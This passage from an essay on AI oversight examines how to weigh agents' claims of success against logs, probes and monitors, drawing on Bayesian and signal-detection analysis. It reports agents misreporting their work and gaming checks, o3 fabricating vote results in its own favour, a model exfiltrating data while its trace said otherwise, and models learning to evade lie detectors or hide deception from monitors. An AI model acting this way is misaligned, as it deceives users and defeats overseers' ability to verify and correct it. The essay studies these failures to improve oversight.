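This calculation assumes that the trace reflects the agent's judgement at least sometimes. Several experiments suggest it does so unevenly. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large openly available models with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the trace could. The models had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if they had not. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. The models backtracked almost only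 in answers where the probes also showed a large change of belief.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in nine smaller models, which most often kept reasoning after they had committed to an answer. Neither experiment involved false reports about work. But noticing that a test failed is closer to easy recall than to hard science, so an agent may well conclude that it failed without writing anything about it.

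An admission of deception in the trace is better evidence than the absence of one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models made public promises in games and often broke them. A language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 such lies for awareness of deception, and for most models, the majority of lies received low ratings. The paper concludes that the models mostly pursued the better payoff without reflecting on the promise. That may be right, but the ratings were based on the traces, so they would also be low for a model that knew it was deceiving but didn't write that down.

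Xiao and colleagues cite a more direct failure. During a cybersecurity task, the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data externally while its trace described responding without using tools.

Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But their value varies by model and may be falling. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. An overseer of such a model should treat a trace with no admission of deception as weaker evidence of honesty. If a deceptive agent admitted deception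 in its trace only one time in ten, the absence of an admission would lower the credence in deception only from 0.10 to 0.09.

Developers can examine a model's internal states as well as its trace. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) finds that agents' internal states indicate whether their later behaviour will be honest or deceptive well before it occurs, and that changing those states shifts the agents towards honesty. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its interpretability work showed that Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. This is the kind of evidence about judgement that step 3 needs, although it concerns actions rather than reports.

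Probes have limits as lie detectors. In *AgentDecept* (2026), they separated cases labelled deceptive from the rest, but missed many deceptive cases when researchers allowed very few false alarms. *AgentDecept* assesses deception by comparing agents' accounts with execution evidence, so a probe trained on its labels may partly learn to recognise misreports, whether or not the agent believed them.

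### Asking the agent, and changing the task

An overseer without access to the model's internals can ask the agent what happened, but the answer is weak evidence either way. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shows a model that falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper tested several ways of detecting such behaviour on one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Follow-up questions scored 0.776, a separate model reading the transcript scored 0.828, and a new "observer" role within the tested model, trained only to describe the assistant accurately, scored 0.907.

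Larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored below 0.7, so access to the model's own weights seems to help. This fits the idea that some of the relevant information isn't in the transcript. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related approach, in which OpenAI trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts.

Sometimes the agent admits the problem when asked. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude models whether they had completed all of their instructions. They typically said at once that they had not, despite having just presented the work as finished. Greenblatt counts this partly in the models' favour, since they didn't lie when asked. It also suggests that the information was available to them all along. But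 the question may have prompted a new judgement, so the answer doesn't establish what the agent judged when it wrote the report.

A better test is to change the task and see whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Model Incrimination* (2026) recommends reading the thinking trace for possible explanations and then testing them this way. In one of its cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a library that already contained many type errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. Its trace contained remarks about how much work the fixes would take.

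Fewer errors led to fewer workarounds, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. If it also knew that the developer would object, it might have tried to hide its cheating. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, but it never chose the narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding effort and found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. They also warned that it might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

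An overseer could rerun the task with the test failure printed on the last line of the output. An agent that had overlooked the failure should now report it. If the agent still reported success, the most plausible innocent explanation, that it had missed the failure, would be much weaker.

Such investigations have often ended with an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists ten examples, one of which has the same structure as the tempting argument. Claude Opus 4.5 found defamatory text about Anthropic in its search results and gave the user invented results instead. Investigators found that the model had thought the text was a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants to hijack a model, and had learned in training to ignore such attacks. The false account would still count as an honesty bug under Xiao and colleagues' definition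 if the model judged it false and the task required a faithful one, even though the model wasn't trying to hide its own failure.

### False reports without a plan to deceive

People who have studied these reports disagree about how much the agent's intent matters. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by whether the agent did the work it reported, regardless of intent. They suggest two explanations, neither of which requires the agent to have believed its report was false. In *specification gaming*, graders during training cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim of completion, so they reward both. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. It may then learn to claim completion instead of achieving it, and the difference appears only when a task is tedious enough to skip. Guo and colleagues add that an agent usually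 sees a tool failure as one short line of text, with no instructions on how to respond, and may not treat it as a reason to stop.

Greenblatt goes further and calls the behaviour misalignment, though a mundane kind. On this view, models try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims, which Greenblatt calls *apparent-success-seeking*. Greenblatt thinks that most of it comes from motivated reasoning and a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and that the models are not consciously plotting. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, but would consider a human colleague who behaved like them "pathologically dishonest". The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks.

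A dispute over o3 in 2025 produced a third position, that some of the model's claims were closer to role-play than to lying. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation Transluce among the work confirming that agents claim actions they never took. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* took the harsher view in its title. But when o3 said it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in under a minute, nobody was likely to believe it, and it gained nothing if they did. A person given the same task might have said the same thing truthfully. A model trained to continue text in the voice of an assistant may add such details because people talk that way.

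However, a false claim that is useless to the user could still have been rewarded in training if a model grading the answers gave higher marks for apparent effort. There is also evidence of intent in a related model, o3-mini. Halstead and Westover gave it tasks beyond its abilities, such as working through a program exactly by hand, and report often finding intentional deception in its thinking trace.

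Role-play explains "All tests passed" much less well than it explains the claim about a weekend of reading. The claim about the tests is easy to believe, and an agent that wants its work accepted has something to gain from making it. The agent may still have written it only because reports on coding tasks usually end that way.

Tekofsky takes the most cautious position. After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the AI Village had recorded many convenient falsehoods but no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. For example, when o3 had to report a vote on whether it should stay in charge of a project, it made up results in its own favour without checking, although nine of the thirteen votes were against it. Tekofsky declines to call such claims lies because the agents' intentions are unknown, and leaves readers to decide.

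These positions conflict less than they seem to about how to respond to one false report. The overseer should reject the claim and repeat the work whatever the agent intended. Intent affects how far to trust the rest of the report and how to fix the problem. If the agent lost the test result from its context, keeping results in view may solve the problem, and its claim to have updated the parser is about as credible as before. If it saw the failure and chose to hide it, its unchecked claims are much less credible, and it may find a way around a simple fix. With a credence in deception of 0.10, checking the parser as well is a reasonable precaution, but accusing the agent of lying is premature.

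## What a record of many contradictions shows

An overseer who has worked with an agent for months may have a whole list of reports that the logs contradicted. Whether the list counts for or against the agent depends on how many reports the overseer checked to compile it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs safety tests by their likelihood ratios, and the same method works here. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether an agent misreports 20% of its results or only 10%, and has independently checked 20 reports:

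| Contradictions in 20 checks | Likelihood ratio, 20% against 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5.5 |

One or two contradictions count in the agent's favour, because the worse agent would probably have produced more. Three are almost neutral, and five are fairly strong evidence against it.

A record of many contradictions is evidence only about the agent's reliability. In the earlier calculation with three hypotheses, a careless agent was more likely than a deceptive one to contradict its log, so more contradictions of the same kind would only strengthen the case for carelessness. To learn about honesty, the overseer has to look at which reports were false and in what circumstances.

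### 160 runs without an admitted failure

In a 2026 browser-agent experiment, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted four small tasks on web pages, 20 times per task. Each run had a success condition, fixed in advance and hidden from the agent, such as the page showing a "Logout" link after a login. When the agent stopped, a program checked the page and compared the result with the agent's claim.

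The table shows how often the agent failed but reported success:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Element count | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false reports of success in 160 runs, and no agent reported a failure. In five more runs of the deletion task, Mistral Small ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion. Because the agents claimed success whether or not they had succeeded, the claim had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was useless as evidence about the task.

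In a separate condition, the author cleared the browser's cookies halfway through a task and reloaded the page. Mistral Small noticed that the login page had come back and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. The author concludes that the agent admits obvious failures but not subtle ones. If so, at least some of the false reports probably came from failures the agent hadn't noticed.

The author had studied the login task most closely with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, which falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs (38%). The failures took the same form, with the agent logging in and then logging itself out by clicking the "Logout" link. In one run, it correctly noted that the link was a sign of success, clicked it, and then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

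The 89 runs came from eight sessions, with failure rates from 10% to 60%. The author takes this spread to mean that any single figure is one draw from a wide distribution, but chance could easily produce it even if the true rate were always 38%. Failure rates in sessions of ten runs would then have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A chi-squared test gives 7.6, where chance alone would give about 7. The rate may have changed between sessions, but the sessions are too small to show it. Three earlier sessions had failure rates of 60%, 60% and 50%, and the author nearly published a stable figure based on them.

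The author acknowledges the other limits. Twenty runs can distinguish 0 failures from 20 but not 12 from 14, and nobody else has repeated the work. The author found five measurement errors in the test software and retracted an earlier claim that the login failure was a general property of browser agents. The company that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn it, so the author can't extend the 38% result.

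### When ten contradictions count as two

All of Llama's login failures seem to have had the same cause, so they say less about the agent in general than 34 unrelated failures would. Kaur gives the standard correction for cases that come in clusters:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the average number in a cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation within a cluster. Ten contradictions from one session with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent contradictions. With the Beta distribution used earlier, ten independent contradictions would lower expected trust from 0.80 to 0.40, but these ten would lower it only to 0.68. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in a likelihood is an approximation.

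Correlations in real data vary widely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions and measured how much of the agent's work each report left out. This measure had a correlation of 0.08 between sessions from the same repository (one project's collection of code). Even with this small correlation, 25 sessions from one repository provide only about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

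At the other extreme, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 questions and 6,750 runs, all at "temperature 0", a setting that removes most randomness. The repeated answers were nearly identical, so treating every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Llama's login runs also used temperature 0, but their outcomes varied widely, so an overseer should measure the correlation between runs instead of guessing it from the settings.

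Kaur treats a hundred test prompts as one trial if the tester chose each in response to the previous answer. Likewise, a false claim that an agent repeats in the same conversation counts as one contradiction.

What counts as a cluster also depends on the question. The 89 Llama runs are roughly 89 separate pieces of evidence for predicting the next login on the same page, but closer to one for predicting how the model would report on a database repair.

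### Which record applies to the next report

According to the write-up of the browser experiment, reliability depends on the combination of model and task. gpt-oss-120b did worse than the other model on the counting task but much better on the deletion task. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, by this argument, the same model should have done better on all of them.

The reversal is weak evidence because the two models had only two successes between them on the counting task. If the models were equally good, both successes would come from the same model about half the time. The effect of the task is much clearer. Mistral Small's rate of false reports averaged 62.5% across tasks, which is close to its rate on the deletion task but more than 27 percentage points away from its rate on each of the others.

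Small changes to the setup also matter. When the author put three decoy links at the top of the login page, "Logout" moved from first place to fourth, and Llama's failure rate fell from 38% to zero in 26 runs. The author points out that this moved the harmful link away from where the agent clicked but didn't fix the agent, which still couldn't detect when it had finished.

Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend testing honesty again whenever developers change the model or the software around it, or give the agent more tools or authority.

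However, an overseer who counts only exact matches will soon have too few cases. Even the 12 false reports in 20 runs of the deletion task are compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%. Giving an old record less weight is usually better than discarding it. Suppose the overseer checked 40 reports from an agent's previous version and found 12 false. If the overseer judges each old check to be worth a quarter of a new one, the 40 old checks count as 10, with 3 false reports. Ten accurate reports from the new version then bring the estimated rate of false reports to 3 in 20, or 15%. Counting old and new checks equally would give 24%, and ignoring the old ones would give zero.

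### Errors that favour the agent

Suppose the overseer finds ten false reports, and all of them make the agent's work look better than it was. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But if the ten reports came from one session and are equivalent to only about two independent ones, it would happen about one time in four, which is unremarkable.

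Random misreading can produce many errors that favour the agent. Suppose an agent fails 90 of 100 tasks and misreads 20% of its results, whether they are failures or successes. It will report 18 failures as successes and 2 successes as failures, so 90% of its errors will favour it. The overseer should therefore compare the share of failures the agent misreports with the share of successes it misreports. In the browser experiment, the agents reported all 91 of these failures as successes and none of the 64 successes as failures. Random misreading can't plausibly explain that difference.

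A bias can be unintentional, though. It could come from a habit of ending reports with good news, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found another possible cause. Agents' reports drifted towards their stated plans as their work departed from those plans, although the reports did not generally resemble the plans more than the work. Few plans include failure, so an agent that filled gaps in its account from its plan would usually err in its own favour.

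A bias that disappears when the agent expects someone to check would be better evidence of intent, though the agent might just be taking more care in those cases.

### A list of incidents is not a sample

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 (57%) involved both deception and overreach, in which the agent knowingly goes beyond its task. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for such incidents in general, because METR chose 18 of the cases for seeming the most interesting in its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, so the list also reflects how much Anthropic publishes.

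METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. But an agent that succeeded would have been less likely to appear on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Smyth and colleagues cite a figure with the same problem. In an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. That share would rise if agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Yang and colleagues add that the analysis identified these reports through developers' corrections and objections in the logs, and developers don't notice every false claim.

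Developers may notice some kinds of contradiction more than others. Suppose an agent overstates its success 50 times and understates it 50 times. The developer notices 40% of the overstatements, because something later breaks, and 10% of the understatements. The developer's list has 20 overstatements and 5 understatements, which looks like a strong bias toward overstatement even though the agent made both errors equally often.

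Suspicion can distort a list further. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of murdering patients. A criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later objected to biased data, an unrealistic model and a mistake in combining the results from three hospitals. They estimated that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25, and she was acquitted in 2010.

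Green and colleagues explain how such bias can arise without anyone being dishonest. An investigator who knows that a suspect was on duty may be quicker to call a death suspicious, and the longer list then seems to confirm the suspicion. An overseer can make the same mistake. Suppose two agents each misreport 20% of the time, but the overseer distrusts one of them and checks 80 of its reports and only 20 of the other's. On average, the overseer will find 16 contradictions from the distrusted agent and 4 from the other.

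Even if an overseer checks every agent equally, some will look bad by chance. If 200 agents each misreport 10% of the time and the overseer checks 20 reports from each, about two agents will have six or more contradictions. The overseer should therefore choose reports at random, record every check, including those that find no contradiction, and test a suspected agent on new reports. Green and colleagues also recommend keeping some investigators from learning facts that could bias them. Here, that could mean hiding the agent's name from whoever compares the report with the log.

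### What a clean record shows

A record without contradictions puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to misreport. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. For 20 trials the limit is about 14%, so even the perfect login records in the browser experiment are consistent with a fairly high failure rate.

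This assumes the checker would have caught a failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared an automated checker with human judgement on 99 claims. The checker accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coding marked as unsupported, so it caught only 41% of them. For this reason, they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. With such a checker, 520 clean results would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.4%. The 41% is rough because the sample was balanced by the checker's own verdicts. An overseer can measure a checker's catch rate by mixing known false reports in with the real ones.

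A mistake in the test can also produce a clean record. The browser experiment tested three kinds of interference with the page and found no false reports of success under any of them, but the test software had been adding a description of the interference to the agent's instructions at exactly the step where the agent would otherwise have failed. For a few hours, the interference itself had seemed to prevent false reports.

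An agent may also behave differently when it expects a check. Suppose an agent misreports 30% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being checked. If it recognises 90% of checks, an overseer who makes 20 of them has a 54% chance of finding no misreports. If it recognised none, the chance would be less than 1 in 1,000. The overseer can reduce this problem by checking ordinary work afterwards against logs that the software keeps anyway, so that nothing during the task signals a check.

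Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Kaur considers whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or half that. Seeing no failures in 520 trials is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. A few dozen good checks can be informative about routine overclaiming because it is common, but they provide very little evidence about whether an agent would lie once in a thousand tasks.

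### Training on the record

Developers who have a log of contradictions will want to train the next model to avoid them, but the model may learn to avoid detection instead. Matt MacDermott illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10 of every 100 training attempts produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers use the test only to reject finished models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train every model to pass and the test is easy to fool, nearly all will pass, and a model that passes probably has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

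A commenter objects that the attempts are not independent, because the ideas behind them may all work or all fail. This is the problem of clustered contradictions again, so a long run of rejected models should lower the developers' confidence in all their ideas.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They called a response deceptive if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicted it, which is close to what an overseer's log of contradictions records. Their training favoured undetected lies over true answers, and true answers over detected lies. When the model could explore by generating its own responses, it sometimes learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. It learned to be honest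 when the detector was accurate enough or when training kept the model close to its honest starting point. Training only on fixed example responses kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training models against monitors of their thinking traces, reports that models evaded the detector when it caught fewer than about 70% of lies and were honest when it caught more than about 80%. A checker that caught 41% would be far below both thresholds, although they come from experiments with small models and may not apply to others. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that, in a more realistic coding environment, some models stayed honest and others learned to hide deception from the detector.

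The easiest way for an agent to avoid contradicting the record may be to leave results out of its reports, because a claim it never made can't be logged as a contradiction. Developers who train on contradictions should also count omissions, since the overseer is no better informed if contradictions fall while omissions rise by the same amount.

Thinking traces are especially easy to spoil as evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid, where possible, training traces to "look nice". Yet *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on final outputs can also make traces look safe. Developers can also train on traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and other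 models to the training signal. An overseer who finds no admission of deception in a trace should consider whether training could have removed it.

The case for training on the log anyway is that it may prevent more false reports than it hides. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott with Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = likelihood ratio of the test × odds of alignment before the test

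Training can weaken the test and still make a model that passes more likely to be aligned. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is higher than MacDermott's 50%. Whether training has this effect in practice depends on the model and the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also points out that alignment methods already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge.

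The essay recommends training on some measures and keeping others for evaluation. For example, developers could train on contradictions about test results and file reviews, and reserve a random set of other tasks, with a separate checker, for evaluation. They can also fix the causes of contradictions, such as test results that drop out of the agent's context, without penalising reports.

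## How human and automated overseers handle conflicting evidence

The calculations so far show what an overseer should believe given the evidence. In practice, both human and language model overseers sometimes miss a contradiction in front of them and sometimes reject work that is fine. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these mistakes an overseer is making.

### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* treats them separately. An overseer who rejects faulty work scores a *hit*, and one who rejects good work raises a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well the overseer tells faulty work from good, and the *criterion*, written *c*, measures how readily the overseer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

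*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A negative *c* means that the overseer leans towards rejecting. As an invented example, suppose two monitors each read 100 false reports and 100 true ones:

| Monitor | False reports rejected | True reports rejected | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
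|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |

The suspicious monitor is less accurate, but it distinguishes true from false reports just as well. It needs a different threshold for rejecting reports, whereas a monitor with low sensitivity would need better evidence or a better model.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this theory to people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two different AI systems can do equally well overall but make different kinds of errors.

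### When the agent describes its own checking

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's account of its own diligence affects a language-model overseer. Each of the 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from real customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or violated exactly one. If the recommendation violated one, the overseer was always shown the excerpt that revealed this.

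The researchers presented the assistant's recommendation with no account of its steps, a four-step summary, or a walk through every criterion. The fullest version also stated that the assistant had re-examined and confirmed one criterion, which was the one violated when the recommendation was wrong. Chen and colleagues call these accounts traces, but they wrote them from a template, so the accounts belong with the report. In half of the conditions, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements.

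The models caught 99.3% of the errors when there was no account and 100% with either of the two longest accounts. In 98.1% of these cases, they also named the criterion that the recommendation violated. But three of the five models rejected far more good recommendations as the accounts grew:

| Good recommendations rejected | No account | Fullest account | No account, labelled evidence | Fullest account, labelled evidence |
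|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models changed much less. Without labels, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. Also without labels, accuracy across all five models fell from 80% to 70% and *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

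A Bayesian overseer who knew how the researchers had produced the accounts would have ignored them. The template praised good and bad recommendations alike, so the likelihood ratio of an account was 1. The models didn't know this, and a wary reader might take so much insistence as a sign of bluffing, but the models gave more mundane reasons for their false rejections. Without labels, they said in about 60% of these cases that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding labels eliminated this complaint. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the models treated a criterion as violated because no excerpt confirmed it, which confuses an unsupported claim with a contradicted one.

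Labelling is easy to adopt when the evidence is a log. If each result includes the test name, program version and time, a monitor has one less reason to reject good work. Asking the monitor how sure it is may not help identify wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

The high detection rate applies only to errors that the visible evidence exposes. Chen and colleagues did not test hidden errors, such as a failure missing from the log or a file the agent never opened, and they acknowledge that a persuasive account might conceal those. The claim that sensitivity didn't change is also less certain than it looks, because *d′* is infinite when an overseer catches every error. Researchers adjust the counts slightly to avoid this, but the result then depends on the adjustment. The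 experiment also can't fully separate the effect of an account's length from that of its insistence, because both mostly increased together.

### False assurances

Evidence can be fully visible and still take work to notice. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations C and C++ functions to check for security flaws, along with notes supposedly from an analysis program. Some notes were false. A *false assurance* stated that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked, and a *false alarm* stated that a repaired function lacked a check it had. A model could refute either by reading the code.

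The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop was 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that a model told a check is missing will look for it, while a model told the check is present has a reason to move on.

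When Liu and Gao asked the model in a separate step to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then ran this step before the main review and showed the model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance. Simply rewording the assurances as claims to verify had produced an 18-point gain at first, but the gain on other functions was only about 7 points and not significant.

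"All tests passed" is also an assurance, so a monitor that reads it while judging the code may accept it without checking, even if the monitor could have refuted it. Comparing the claim with the log first, as a separate task, is safer.

### Checking claims against the records

*FaithDetector*, which Yang and colleagues built to check coding agents' reports, uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence. Its guide for these checks is a set of categories of unfaithful claim that the researchers had found in real sessions. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

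| | Unfaithful claims caught | Share of flags that were right | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 2.2% | 93.1% |
| Baseline | 59.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% | 80.4% |

These rates imply a *d′* of about 3.1 for FaithDetector and 2.0 for the baseline, so the detector is better at telling the claims apart, not just more inclined to flag them. In one report, the agent claimed to have built an "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector detected the discrepancy. The comparison can't show how much the categories contributed, because the baseline also lacked the detector's claim-by-claim procedure.

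The score measures the detector's agreement with the researchers' labels. The researchers based those labels on the same kind of records that the detector read, so if a record was wrong, the researchers and the detector could both have accepted a false claim. The researchers also left out claims that the records couldn't settle, although an overseer may need the most help with those.

Some labels depend on how much proof a claim needs. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but a stricter overseer might have accepted the flag.

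The share of correct flags would also fall if agents became more accurate. In the test, about 21% of claims were unfaithful. If only 2% were, and the detector still caught unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged faithful ones at the same rates, about 44% of its flags would be correct.

### Weighing a source against one's own answer

FaithDetector compares a claim with records but doesn't have to decide how much to trust a source. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests how models make that decision with its *Bayesian-witness benchmark*. A model chooses between two answers using clues of known accuracy, which determine how confident it should be. Another source then asserts the opposite answer and states how often it is right. The model should switch only if the source's stated reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer.

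A model that is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer. If a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, the odds fall by a factor of 3, to about 1.3 to 1, so the model should keep its answer. If the source that disagrees is right 90% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of 9, so the model should switch.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, chose correctly 64% of the time, or 72% when its instructions stated the rule. Training it to prefer correct choices over incorrect ones raised its accuracy to 84%, averaged over three training runs. When trained only to imitate correct choices, it was 50% accurate. The preference training also raised the accuracy of a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 60% to 87%.

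Yang and Yeung also tried simpler training against flattery, which taught the Qwen model to resist mere pressure and accept reasoned testimony but ignored whether the source was reliable. As they put more weight on accepting testimony, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of sources no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. A monitor trained this way would become more open to worthless reports as well as good logs.

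Even the successful training made the model less likely to trust an independent audit over a source's claim about its own reliability. When the two conflicted, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. An agent could therefore mislead such an overseer by exaggerating its own accuracy. The benchmark also gives each source's reliability as a number, while a real overseer usually has to estimate it from past checks.

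### What people do

An experiment with a coding agent shows where human checking breaks down. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. In the 71 usable tasks of this kind, participants progressed as follows:

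| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). Most of the failures happened before participants had any contrary evidence to weigh. Once they had evidence that could reveal the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases and misread it in the other five. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

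A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

People can also trust an agent's account over what is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In one session, a participant believed the agent's written record, which listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

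In the second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. With a later interface, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

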